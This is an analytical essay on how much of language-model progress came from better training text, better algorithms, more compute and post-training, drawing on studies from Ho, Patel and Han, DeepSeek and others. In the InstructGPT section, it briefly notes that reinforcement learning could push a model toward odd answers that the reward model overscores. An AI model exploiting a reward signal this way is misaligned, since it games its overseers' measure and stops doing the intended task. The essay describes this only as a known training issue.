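AlphaFold 2's competitors had nearly the same data as DeepMind, so it is fairly safe to credit the model's design for its success. The causes of progress in language models are harder to separate because developers changed both their model recipes and their training text almost every year between 2019 and 2025, usually while using more compute as well. Researchers first measured the combined gains from recipes and text, and only later tried to separate them.

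### How fast the compute requirement falls

The often-repeated estimate that the compute needed for a language model of a given quality falls about threefold a year comes from Ho and colleagues. Their formula lets each model's effective parameters and text grow over time. The 231 models they could use had scores on Wikipedia articles or on Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They tried about 90 versions of the formula, testing each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its score from the others.

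Compute is about 6ND, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of effective parameters and effective text. As a made-up example, if a parameter becomes worth two old ones after 24 months and a token of text does after 12, a unit of compute becomes worth two old ones after 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8. The team's main estimate is also 8 months, which means the compute requirement falls 2.8-fold each year. The 90% interval runs from about 2 to 22 months, or from a 64-fold to a 1.5-fold fall each year.

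The team also tried a more direct check, comparing the compute used by models that matched the loss of Megatron-LM, a 2019 Nvidia model. The compute needed had halved every 11.7 months, or every 16.6 months for a second target. These rates are roughly 2-fold and 1.7-fold a year, noticeably slower than the headline rate, though the team considered the method too unreliable to depend on.

Ho and colleagues then used Shapley values to divide the improvement between pairs of models. The published version gives these shares:

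| From | To | More parameters | More text | Better use of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-3 | 50% | 26% | 24% |
| LSTM (2016) | GPT-3 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-2 | 57% | 38% | 5% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-3 | 63% | 30% | 7% |

From comparisons like these, the team concluded that 60–95% of the gains came from "compute scaling" and 5–40% from algorithms. Epoch AI's summary more accurately attributes the larger share to more compute and more training data. The gains in the "more text" column could fairly be credited to data. The last column combines better text with better methods for learning from it, so no column measures the effect of algorithms alone.

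### Laboratories with different software

The formula assumes that every laboratory had equally good software in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that this assumption can make the estimate too high or too low, because laboratories decide how much text and compute to use after they know how good their methods are.

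If the companies with the best methods also train on the most text, the fit attributes some of the methods' effect to the extra text and overestimates its value. A year's improvement then seems to be worth less extra text than it is, and the estimate of progress is too low. The estimate is too high if a company with excellent methods chooses to train on little text. Its model does well anyway, so the amount of text looks unimportant, and matching a year's improvement seems to take an enormous amount of it.

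Whitfill simulated both cases, using the dates and dataset sizes from Ho's collection and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. When better methods went with more text (a correlation of 0.5), the fitted rate was only 16.5% a year. When they went with less text (−0.5), it was 93%. These estimates depend on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to guess.

There is some evidence that the estimated 2.8-fold yearly gain is too high. In controlled experiments, where the algorithm stays fixed, the exponent on the amount of text is about 0.37, but Ho's team got about 0.04. Doubling the text shrinks the data term of the loss by 23% with the first exponent and by under 3% with the second. In what Whitfill calls a first pass, Whitfill concludes that the growth rate is overstated about ninefold, which would reduce the yearly gain to about 12%. Ho's team had attributed its low exponent to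 the scale of the models in its collection, but Ho later called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in the Epoch AI newsletter.

A later study, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), avoids part of the problem. It combined 1,324 results from 179 models and 38 tests into a single capability scale. To isolate the effect of compute, it compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, since each generation shares one training recipe. On average, multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) raised capability by 0.168 units. Among leading models, capability at a fixed amount of compute rose by 0.297 units a year. A year of better software therefore raised capability as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

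The result depends heavily on which Llama generation is used. The first gives 5× a year, the second 4× and the third 20×, and the whole range is 1× to 50×. But a simpler comparison in the newsletter is consistent with a gain of several-fold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does far better on the MMLU exam questions, which implies an improvement of 2× to 5× a year.

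### The argument that most of the gain is better text

In August 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that most of what people call "algorithmic progress" is better data. He compared Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, with Alibaba's Qwen3 from 2025. The two have almost the same architecture and training setup, yet Qwen3 is much more capable. Millidge attributed this to Llama 2 having trained on lightly filtered web pages, and Qwen3 on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. He likened the change to the Flynn effect, the long rise in human IQ scores, and to coaching a child for one exam.

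He also pointed out that Scale AI and Surge AI, which pay people to write and label training examples, each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it apparently from AI laboratories. He acknowledged that the laboratories spend much more on compute, and sceptics add that they probably also spend much more on researchers and experiments.

Millidge described the argument as a judgement from experience. In the Qwen3 comparison, some of the difference in performance is due to the amount of training text and compute. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens and Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion, so Qwen3 also had many times more compute than Llama 2 models of similar size.

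Earlier experiments give firmer support. In 2023 Microsoft trained Phi-1, a programming model with 1.3 billion parameters, on 6 billion tokens of carefully chosen web text and 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises that GPT-3.5 wrote. It solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding test, more than an open model about 12 times its size did. But Phi-1's training compute doesn't include the compute used to train GPT-3.5, and some of the exercises closely resembled the test problems.

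DataComp-LM, a 2024 project by a large group of universities and companies, was a better-controlled experiment. It gave participants a pool of 240 trillion tokens of web text and standard training recipes, and let them change only how they selected and mixed the text. Filtering with a trained classifier mattered most. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the best selection scored 64% on MMLU, 6.6 points above the previous best model with fully open data, and took 40% less compute to train.

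### Loss and test scores give different answers

A forum user who shared Millidge's essay cited Gundlach and colleagues' paper on the Transformer as support, but other readers objected that the paper suggested the opposite. In the version they quoted, specific changes in model design and training accounted for a 6,930-fold gain, out of the 22,000-fold total that Ho's team had estimated. That left only a factor of about three for everything else, including better text. The user accepted the objection and added a correction.

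One of Gundlach's co-authors then warned against both readings, because the paper measures loss, not how well models do useful tasks. The distinction matters a lot for the dispute about data. If a developer replaces half of a corpus's forum chatter with worked mathematics problems, the model will probably do better on exams but may become worse at predicting forum chatter. The new corpus could then look useless or harmful when measured by loss on ordinary text.

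Ho's threefold estimate uses loss on Wikipedia and Penn Treebank, so it may contain little of the improvement Millidge had in mind. The sixfold estimate uses test scores and should contain more of it. The estimates differ in the expected direction, but their ranges are so wide that the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Seven recipes crossed with seven corpora

Millidge suggested settling the question by training old and new model recipes on old and new text with the same compute. Patel and Han published a small version of this experiment in September 2026, using one public model recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. For 2019 they used GPT-2's recipe and OpenWebText. For 2025 they used UltraFineWeb and the recipe of OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The two recipes differed mainly in the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule, the encoding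 of word positions, the normalisation and the starting weights.

They trained models with five budgets, from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. For each combination and budget, they varied network size and the amount of text, and used held-out loss to find the best split. Every run used the same tokenizer and passage length of 2,048 tokens. They also tuned the peak learning rate, since a badly chosen one can make a good recipe look poor.

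Patel and Han scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. They couldn't rank the corpora by loss on each corpus's own text, because some text is easier to predict. They plotted the OLMES score against compute and measured how much less compute a newer recipe or corpus needed to match an older one.

At 10^19 FLOP, newer text gave a 12.0× gain in compute efficiency and newer recipes gave 3.7×. A model could therefore reach the old score with about 8 × 10^17 FLOP if it were trained on the best text, or about 2.7 × 10^18 FLOP if it used the better recipe instead.

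These are tiny models by current standards. The largest budget is about an eighth of what OpenAI used for the first GPT. By Chinchilla's rule of 20 tokens per parameter, it would be enough to train a network of about 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens of text. Even OpenWebText has 9 billion tokens, so none of the corpora would have run out. The experiment therefore mostly measured the quality of the text rather than the advantage of having more of it.

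### Fifteen-fold or forty-four-fold

Patel and Han base their claim that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent on a simple sum that explains 88% of the variance in test scores. If the compute savings were also independent, they should multiply, but Patel and Han's yearly figures show that they don't.

| | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Newer recipes alone | 1.24× | 3.7× |
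| Newer text alone | 1.51× | 12.0× |
| The two gains multiplied | 1.87× | 44× |
| Newer recipe and newer text together, as measured | 1.57× | 15× |

Measurement error doesn't easily explain the difference. The one-standard-deviation range for the joint gain is 1.49× to 1.65× a year, or about 11× to 20× over the six years. Even the low ends of the ranges for the two separate gains multiply to about 26×.

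The compute savings from newer text and newer recipes overlap substantially. After switching to the newest text, a developer would cut compute by only another factor of 1.25 by switching recipes (15 divided by 12), while one who had switched recipes first would cut it by a factor of about 4 by switching text. The Shapley method averages over the two orders, which gives text about 7× and recipes about 2.1×. On a logarithmic scale, text accounts for 72% of the gain.

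This is compatible with the 88% figure, which describes test scores at a single budget of 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. A simple sum can fit most of a 49-cell grid and still miss badly where the newest recipe is combined with the newest text. Patel and Han also trained only one model for each cell, so some of the other 12% is noise. The finding that newer text mattered more still holds, but the claim of independence is only loosely true for scores and is false for compute.

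Several individual results were odd. The Pile, a 2020 corpus that includes medical papers, computer code and patents, did much worse than OpenWebText, probably because the tests are in ordinary English and little of that variety helps. The GPT-NeoX recipe, which is newer than GPT-2's, did better at smaller budgets but worse at the largest. Patel and Han attribute the reversal to noise in the tests.

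They also warn that their experiment may favour newer text over newer recipes. Many recipe changes help mainly with large networks or long passages, neither of which they tested. Careful selection helps a small network because its capacity is limited, but a large one may learn more from a bigger, messier corpus. Strict filtering at that scale would force a developer to repeat the same text dozens of times, which usually works less well. The tests probably favour the newer corpora too, since developers built the filters to find text that raises scores on such tests.

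### A 600-fold cheaper GPT-2

An informal calculation for larger models gives a similar picture. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, wrote nanochat, a small open program for training language models. In early 2026 it could match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 for the original run. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) proposes one way to account for the 600-fold fall:

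| Source of saving | Guessed factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
| Better text | 8× |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× |
| Code that uses the chips more efficiently | 2.5× |

These guesses come from general estimates, not experiments on nanochat, and the essay presents them only as plausible. It also estimates the gain from learning algorithms since 2018, apart from the Transformer, at under tenfold, or about 30% a year. This is close to Patel and Han's figure of 24% a year for recipes.

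Critics replied that this leaves out most of what has been invented. The models of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot use dozens of methods that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test, and the critics attribute a factor of about two to one of them alone, the optimizer Muon. They also cited DeepMind's Gopher, a 2021 model that didn't learn from synthetic text or from a larger model. It matched the scores of two open model families from 2023 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with about a tenth of the compute.

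But DeepMind also trained Gopher on better text, with about 20 times as many books as the Pile, which the open families used. The text could explain the gap as well as DeepMind's methods could, and nobody has tested this by training a model on the Pile with those methods.

### Better methods on the same text

The NanoGPT speedrun is evidence for the algorithm account, because its rules forbid changes to the training text. Participants compete to train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible. The loss is measured on held-out pages from FineWeb, a public web corpus. Participants may change nearly everything else.

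Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024) lists the NanoGPT speedrun records up to early 2025. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports a record of 2 minutes 20 seconds by autumn 2025. Wang (2026) reported a record of 77 seconds in June 2026.

| Date | Time | Change behind the record |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Karpathy's baseline |
| June 2024 | 31.4 minutes | Tuned learning rate, newer encoding of word positions |
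| Early October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | Muon optimizer |
| Mid-October 2024 | 15.2 minutes | New type of neuron, normalisation and starting weights |
| November 2024 | 5.0 minutes | Attention over much longer stretches of text |
| January 2025 | 2.9 minutes | Smaller batches of text |
| Autumn 2025 | 2.3 minutes | Many small changes |
| June 2026 | 1.3 minutes | Not given |

The total speed-up is about 35-fold in two years. Some of it came from ordinary engineering, such as upgrading the underlying software library, which saved 1.1 minutes. But in the first eight months, training time fell 15-fold while the number of tokens needed fell 14-fold, from 10 billion to 0.73 billion, so most of that early progress came from learning more per token.

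The baseline run took about 7 × 10^18 FLOP, within the range that Patel and Han tested. Participants got about 14× from methods alone in eight months, while Patel and Han found 3.7× from six years of published recipes. The two results measure different things. Participants tune their methods for one network size and one target loss, starting from a lightly tuned baseline, while the developers of OLMo-2 needed a recipe that would work reliably for much larger models.

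The gains seem to shrink with scale. In October 2024 the organisers applied the speedrun's methods to a network with 1.5 billion parameters, about 12 times as many as the speedrun's own. It matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag for $233, while Karpathy's version cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. In the speedrun itself, the record at the time was more than three times faster than the baseline. The organisers also expect some of the tricks to fail in larger models, particularly those that restrict what the network can compute.

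Finding new methods takes compute too. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) describes two AI agents working on a version of the contest that counts training steps and allows changes only to the optimizer, the starting weights and similar settings. In two weeks the agents made about 10,000 runs, used 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips and cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. Prime Intellect's later comparison of 18 AI models, *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, reports a best result of 2,726 steps, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The usual accounts count such savings as algorithmic progress but leave out the compute used to find them.

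### Magic's fifty-fold claim

In September 2026, Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programming, reported a much larger gain at a much larger scale. According to its paper *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), Magic's model matched the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute. Magic used about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, half as much as GPT-3, whereas DeepSeek used 9.7 × 10^24. Magic compared the models by their loss on private code, recent research papers and unpublished mathematics problems, so its model could not have memorised the answers.

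The company attributes the gain to tens of changes in architecture, optimizer, training objective and data curation, which multiply together. It doesn't say how much each contributed, and unlike the speedrun it didn't hold the text fixed. The results by subject suggest that the text mattered a good deal:

| Test text | Compute saving over DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|
| Computer science papers | 120× |
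| Engineering papers | 48× |
| Physics papers | 29× |
| Mathematics papers | 21× |

A better optimizer or architecture should help about equally in all four subjects. The mix of training text more easily explains a sixfold spread, since Magic deliberately favours software and AI research. DeepSeek's mix will differ too, so the table can't show how much of the saving comes from either company's choices.

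Part of the gain could also come from how the two companies divided their compute between model size and training text. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on 33 trillion tokens, or about 675 per active parameter. That is far above Chinchilla's ratio of 20, which makes it an inefficient way to reduce loss with a given amount of compute. Magic hasn't published its parameter and token counts, so the size of this effect is unknown.

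Magic reports that it tried ideas from the speedrun contest and that many of them didn't improve large models. It now tests every change on three models that span a hundredfold range of compute, and keeps a change only if the trend suggests it will help at full scale. By its own measure, the company's recipe became about 500 times more efficient between late 2024 and September 2026, with most of the gain in the last few months of that period.

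### How much text is left

Most of the corpora Patel and Han tested are different selections from the same archive, Common Crawl. Developers can't keep improving their selection of pages from it indefinitely, a limit that doesn't apply to better methods.

Public text is also finite. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated that people had written the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens of public text good enough for training, with an uncertainty of about threefold either way. They expected developers to run out of it between 2026 and 2032. GPT-3 was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 33 trillion, about a ninth of the estimated stock.

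Developers have begun using AI models to write new training text. Patel and Han didn't test how well this works, but they think pretraining progress would stall if it works badly. They also cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who noted that many past improvements in corpora are the kind that automated researchers could find by trial and error. An AI agent could train small models on different selections of text and keep the best selection, much as agents already do with optimizers.

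Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers a harder case, in which AI systems need millions of recorded examples of every job and collecting them takes years or decades. Forethought expects such shortages to slow progress but doubts they would stop it from accelerating.

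## Post-training and reasoning models

Better training text and recipes help a model predict text, but they don't by themselves make it a good assistant. A model that has only been pretrained may follow a question with more questions, because web pages often do. Developers deal with this in post-training, which took little data and compute until 2024 and was used mainly to change how models behave. Since then, developers have also used it to teach models to work through hard problems.

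### Learning from human ratings

OpenAI's InstructGPT is the best-documented early case. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote good answers to some of about 13,000 training prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate such answers. For another set of about 33,000 prompts, they ranked between four and nine of the models' answers from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a separate network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r. For every pair of ranked answers, training reduced

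−ln σ(r_better − r_worse)

Here σ is the function in Erdil and Besiroglu's accuracy formula. If the reward model gives the better answer a score of 2 and the worse one 0, σ(2) is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 2.13.

GPT-3 then answered about 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) made high-scoring answers more likely. Because the model could drift towards odd answers that the reward model scored too highly, a penalty kept it close to the version trained by imitation.

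The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. The imitation stage took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of compute and the reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. Together, the two stages used less than 2% as much compute as pretraining, though this leaves out the reward model and the contractors' work.

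The amount of training data mattered less than how closely it resembled customers' requests. Ouyang's team also trained GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. Both resulting models did slightly worse than the model trained to imitate the contractors, and people preferred InstructGPT to either one nearly 80% of the time. The public collections consist largely of tasks with easily scored answers, such as classification. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

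The contractors behind the 1.3-billion-parameter result judged how helpful the answers were, not how much the model knew, so the result doesn't mean that human ratings are worth a hundredfold increase in model size for every purpose. Reinforcement learning at first lowered scores on reading-comprehension and translation tests, and OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining text back in.

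### Training on answers that a computer can check

Computers can check answers to mathematics problems and run programs against tests at a scale that human raters can't match. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first o1 models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning but didn't publish the method. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

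DeepSeek began with V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. It trained a first version, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning, without first teaching the model to imitate example answers. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, each with its reasoning. A program gave one reward for a correct final answer and another for using the required format, but nothing judged the reasoning itself.

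An algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) compared each answer's reward r with those of the other 15:

A = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, then without the format reward the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A is about +1.7 for each correct answer and −0.6 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, they score the same and the model learns nothing about solving the problem. The method therefore depends on a pretrained model that already gets some hard questions right.

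The training used fairly few questions. DeepSeek lists 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in competitive programming, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. The exact number is unclear, because DeepSeek also reports that R1-Zero's training went through the questions 1.6 times, which would imply about 200,000 of them. R1-Zero's training took 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. As in AlphaGo Zero's self-play, the model wrote nearly all of the text it learned from.

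R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added rewards for helpfulness and about 800,000 worked examples, most of them correct answers from an earlier stage of R1's own training. DeepSeek-V3 is the same pretrained model with conventional post-training, so the table shows the effects of different kinds of post-training.

| Test | Pretrained only | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
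|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 15.6% | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | not given | 36.2% | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 87.1% | 88.5% | 88.8% | 90.8% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 58.6% | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers raised the mathematics score fivefold and hardly changed the MMLU score, but it made the model worse at following instructions. The extra examples and helpfulness rewards fixed the problem with instructions but raised the mathematics score by only two points.

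Memorised test questions probably don't explain the mathematics gain. DeepSeek took its mathematics training questions from competitions held before 2023, and R1 solved 75% of the problems in AIME 2025, which was held after the model was trained.

### What it cost, and which parts mattered

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 Nvidia H800 chips for 198 hours. Including R1 and its training examples, the total was 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. Pretraining used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND formula, counting only the 37 billion parameters that process each token. If the chips had run constantly at their top speed of about 10^15 operations a second, post-training would have used less than a sixth of that. The real share was probably much smaller, because chips generating text rarely run near their top speed. The chip-hour total excludes DeepSeek's earlier experiments on smaller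 models.

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024. It needs less memory than PPO, an algorithm from 2017, because it doesn't train a second network to predict the reward. GRPO also made training easier. In DeepSeek's test on mathematics problems with a small model, PPO did considerably worse at the usual default setting, but came close to GRPO after careful tuning.

The pretrained model mattered more. The same training failed to improve the AIME scores of a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts, but it did improve the scores of models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters. However, a 7-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for its ordinary instruction-trained version. Pretraining on more mathematics may therefore partly make up for a model's smaller size.

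DeepSeek also tried the tree search that AlphaGo used and gave it up. A text can continue in far more ways than a game, and the team couldn't train a value network good enough to guide the search. DeepSeek did improve R1-Zero by allowing longer answers. When it doubled the maximum length late in training, the answers' length and accuracy both jumped.

Extra compute while answering helped much more once training had taught a model to use it, so reasoning models are not just ordinary models with more compute for each answer. When DeepSeek had GPT-4o, an ordinary model, answer each AIME 2024 problem 64 times and took the most common answer, its score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

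### How few examples are enough

Several teams have post-trained models on very few examples. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) chose 1,000 questions for quality, difficulty and variety from a pool of 59,000, each with reasoning and a solution written by Google's Gemini. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters, to imitate these examples, which took 26 minutes on 16 chips.

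The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and then to 56.7% when the team made it reason for longer. Whenever the model generated the marker that ends its reasoning, a program replaced the marker with the word "Wait". The benefit flattened out after about six of these replacements.

Training on all 59,000 examples brought no substantial further gain, and training on 1,000 chosen at random gave much worse results. Only 53.6% of the solutions in the curated set of 1,000 were correct, so the model seems to have learned how to work through problems more than facts or answers. The successor, s1.1, kept the dataset small but took its reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). Muennighoff's team found that s1.1 performed better, which is evidence that the source of the examples matters too.

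DeepSeek trained models of the same size as s1, which allows a rough comparison.

| Post-training of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Alibaba's instruction training | 26.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable questions, over 10,000 steps | 47.0% |
| 1,000 examples from Gemini | 50.0% |
| 1,000 examples from Gemini, and forced to reason for longer | 56.7% |
| 800,000 examples from the DeepSeek-R1 project | 72.6% |

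AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and the two teams tested their models differently. Still, the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be noise. Copying a stronger model did better than learning by trial and error and took much less compute. As with other kinds of distillation, though, that compute figure excludes the compute that went into Gemini and DeepSeek-R1.

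In LIMO, another 2025 experiment, the same Alibaba model scored about 57% on AIME 2024 after training on 817 carefully chosen examples. Also in 2025, researchers at the University of Washington and Microsoft used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on a single question. Its score on a set of 500 competition problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score as training on about 1,200 questions gave.

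"One example" is a little misleading, because the model wrote many different answers to that question during training. But the gain clearly didn't come from new questions. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes from the s1 result that the ability to reason is already latent in the pretrained model. This fits Pachocki's view that later methods mostly harness what pretraining produces, and also the failure of DeepSeek's smaller models, which apparently had less latent ability.

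All these experiments tested models on competition mathematics, which has many worked solutions on the web. A thousand examples may be far too few to teach a skill that is rare in the pretraining text.

### Buying more reinforcement learning

Developers have also increased the compute for this stage. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it had used about ten times as much training compute for o3 as for o1. Later that year, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a study from Meta and several universities, used more than 400,000 chip-hours to measure how performance changes as compute increases. Performance followed an S-shaped curve, which rises quickly and then levels off. Some changes to the algorithm raised the plateau, while others only made the model reach it sooner.

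The plateau seen in reinforcement learning has not appeared in pretraining so far. It doesn't necessarily limit the whole approach, since a developer can start from a better pretrained model or add harder questions.

Harder questions have become expensive. For an AI agent, a question is usually an environment, meaning a simulated workplace with a task and a program that checks the result. A simple one might be a copy of a software project with a bug, and tests that pass only once the bug is fixed. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Epoch AI repeated the figure in its January 2026 account of the market. The spending was not confirmed, but the discussion shows how much a leading company thought this kind of data was worth.

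Checking the answers also takes compute. DeepSeek used little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took so long to run. R1 improved only modestly over DeepSeek-V3, from 42.0% to 49.2%, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems.

### GPT-4o and o3

OpenAI's models provide a comparison at a larger scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on 37 tests into one number (Todd, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 scored 127 and 149 on the index, although they had roughly the same pretraining loss in the record that OpenAI published in November 2026. Lorica credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and so, as Kaplan notes, doesn't affect pretraining loss.

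Epoch AI's own table puts o3 slightly lower, at 147, so the gap is 20 to 22 points. Epoch found that the best score among models without this kind of reasoning rose by 6 points a year, so the gap equals more than three years of progress at that rate. OpenAI released the two models 11 months apart. Converting points to years assumes that a point represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale, which depends on the index's statistical model.

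The comparison rules out better text prediction as the main cause of the gain, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The o3 model also uses far more compute on each answer, and OpenAI presumably improved its other post-training methods between the two releases. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, and two models can have the same loss on that code but different losses on other kinds of text.

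### When each company sped up

Progress on the index sped up across the whole field at about the same time. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first o1 models, compared with 6 for models of the older kind. In a separate analysis, it dates the change to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1, and says the acceleration "roughly coincides" with the rise of reasoning models. Estimates of when a trend changed are imprecise, but if the April date is right, something else had already started to speed up progress.

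Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well eight kinds of curve fit four measures of capability. On three of them, two straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times faster than the others. The three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

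The fourth measure was WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to write working code without outside tools, and progress on it showed no acceleration. This could mean that the gains are confined to the kinds of task that developers train on, but Epoch had only about a year of earlier WeirdML results, too few to be confident.

In November 2026 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist separated the index by developer in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, and argued that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Each company's rate was steady before and after its single speed-up.

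The blogger suggests that Anthropic's speed-up may have had the same cause as OpenAI's, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which reached Anthropic about a year later. Many people had instead credited AI coding agents that helped Anthropic's researchers, but such agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speed-up. The field is also not moving four times as fast as before 2024, as it should be if two separate causes had each doubled the pace.

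I think this is stronger evidence against the coding-agent explanation than for the alternative, because the data for each company are sparse and noisy, and nobody outside Anthropic knows when it scaled up reinforcement learning. But the staggered timing counts against a shared cause such as cheaper chips, which would have reached both companies at about the same time.

In *gw's Shortform*, another forum user, gw (2026), treats it as common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years before early 2026. If so, OpenAI's gains in that period had to come mostly from later stages of training, which is consistent with the similar losses of GPT-4o and o3.

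### How old the ingredients were

| Ingredient | Date | Used in | Age then (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning rule that PPO and GRPO build on | 1992 | InstructGPT | 30 |
| PPO | 2017 | InstructGPT | 5 |
| Reward model trained on human comparisons | 2017 | InstructGPT | 5 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | InstructGPT | 2 |
| Contractors' answers and rankings | Collected for the project | InstructGPT | About 0 |
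| Prompting a model to reason step by step | 2022 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3 |
| Competition mathematics questions | Before 2023 | DeepSeek-R1 | Over 2 |
| Nvidia H800 chip | 2023 | DeepSeek-R1 | 2 |
| GRPO | 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | December 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0 |
| The model's own answers | During training | DeepSeek-R1 | 0 |

Judging by dates, data was the more likely driver of InstructGPT, because the algorithms were five years old and the ratings were new. For DeepSeek-R1, the conclusion depends on whether the dataset means the questions, which are older than GRPO, or the model's answers to them, which are newer than everything else.

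### An old algorithm, a new method or compute in a new place

Morris argues that reasoning models combine an old algorithm with a new source of feedback. He is right about the algorithm, since PPO nearly matched GRPO and both descend from the 1992 REINFORCE rule. He is less convincing about the feedback, because problems with checkable answers were available long before reasoning models appeared in 2024.

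DeepSeek's failures with small models suggest instead that developers first needed a pretrained model good enough to solve some hard problems by itself. Training such a model took a lot of text and compute, which the usual accounts attribute to pretraining. DeepSeek says a model's potential is brought out by "hard reasoning questions, a reliable verifier, and sufficient computational resources", a list that includes data and compute but no particular algorithm.

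Those who credit algorithms can reply that the hard part is finding a procedure that works. DeepSeek had to discover that it could leave out imitation at the start, reward only the final answer and let responses grow very long. It also had to abandon plausible alternatives, including tree search and rewards for each step of reasoning. OpenAI had a working method first and kept it secret, which suggests that it considered the method valuable.

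The compute account fits what happened after the method worked. InstructGPT's post-training took under 2% of the compute used for its pretraining, and DeepSeek-R1's took less than a sixth. A company that starts from such a small share can multiply its compute for reinforcement learning by ten, perhaps more than once, while its total budget grows slowly. Once reinforcement learning uses about as much compute as pretraining, its compute can grow only as fast as the total budget. This would produce fast progress at each company soon after it adopted the method, and slower gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. The index doesn't yet show a slowdown at either company, so that part of the explanation is still a prediction.

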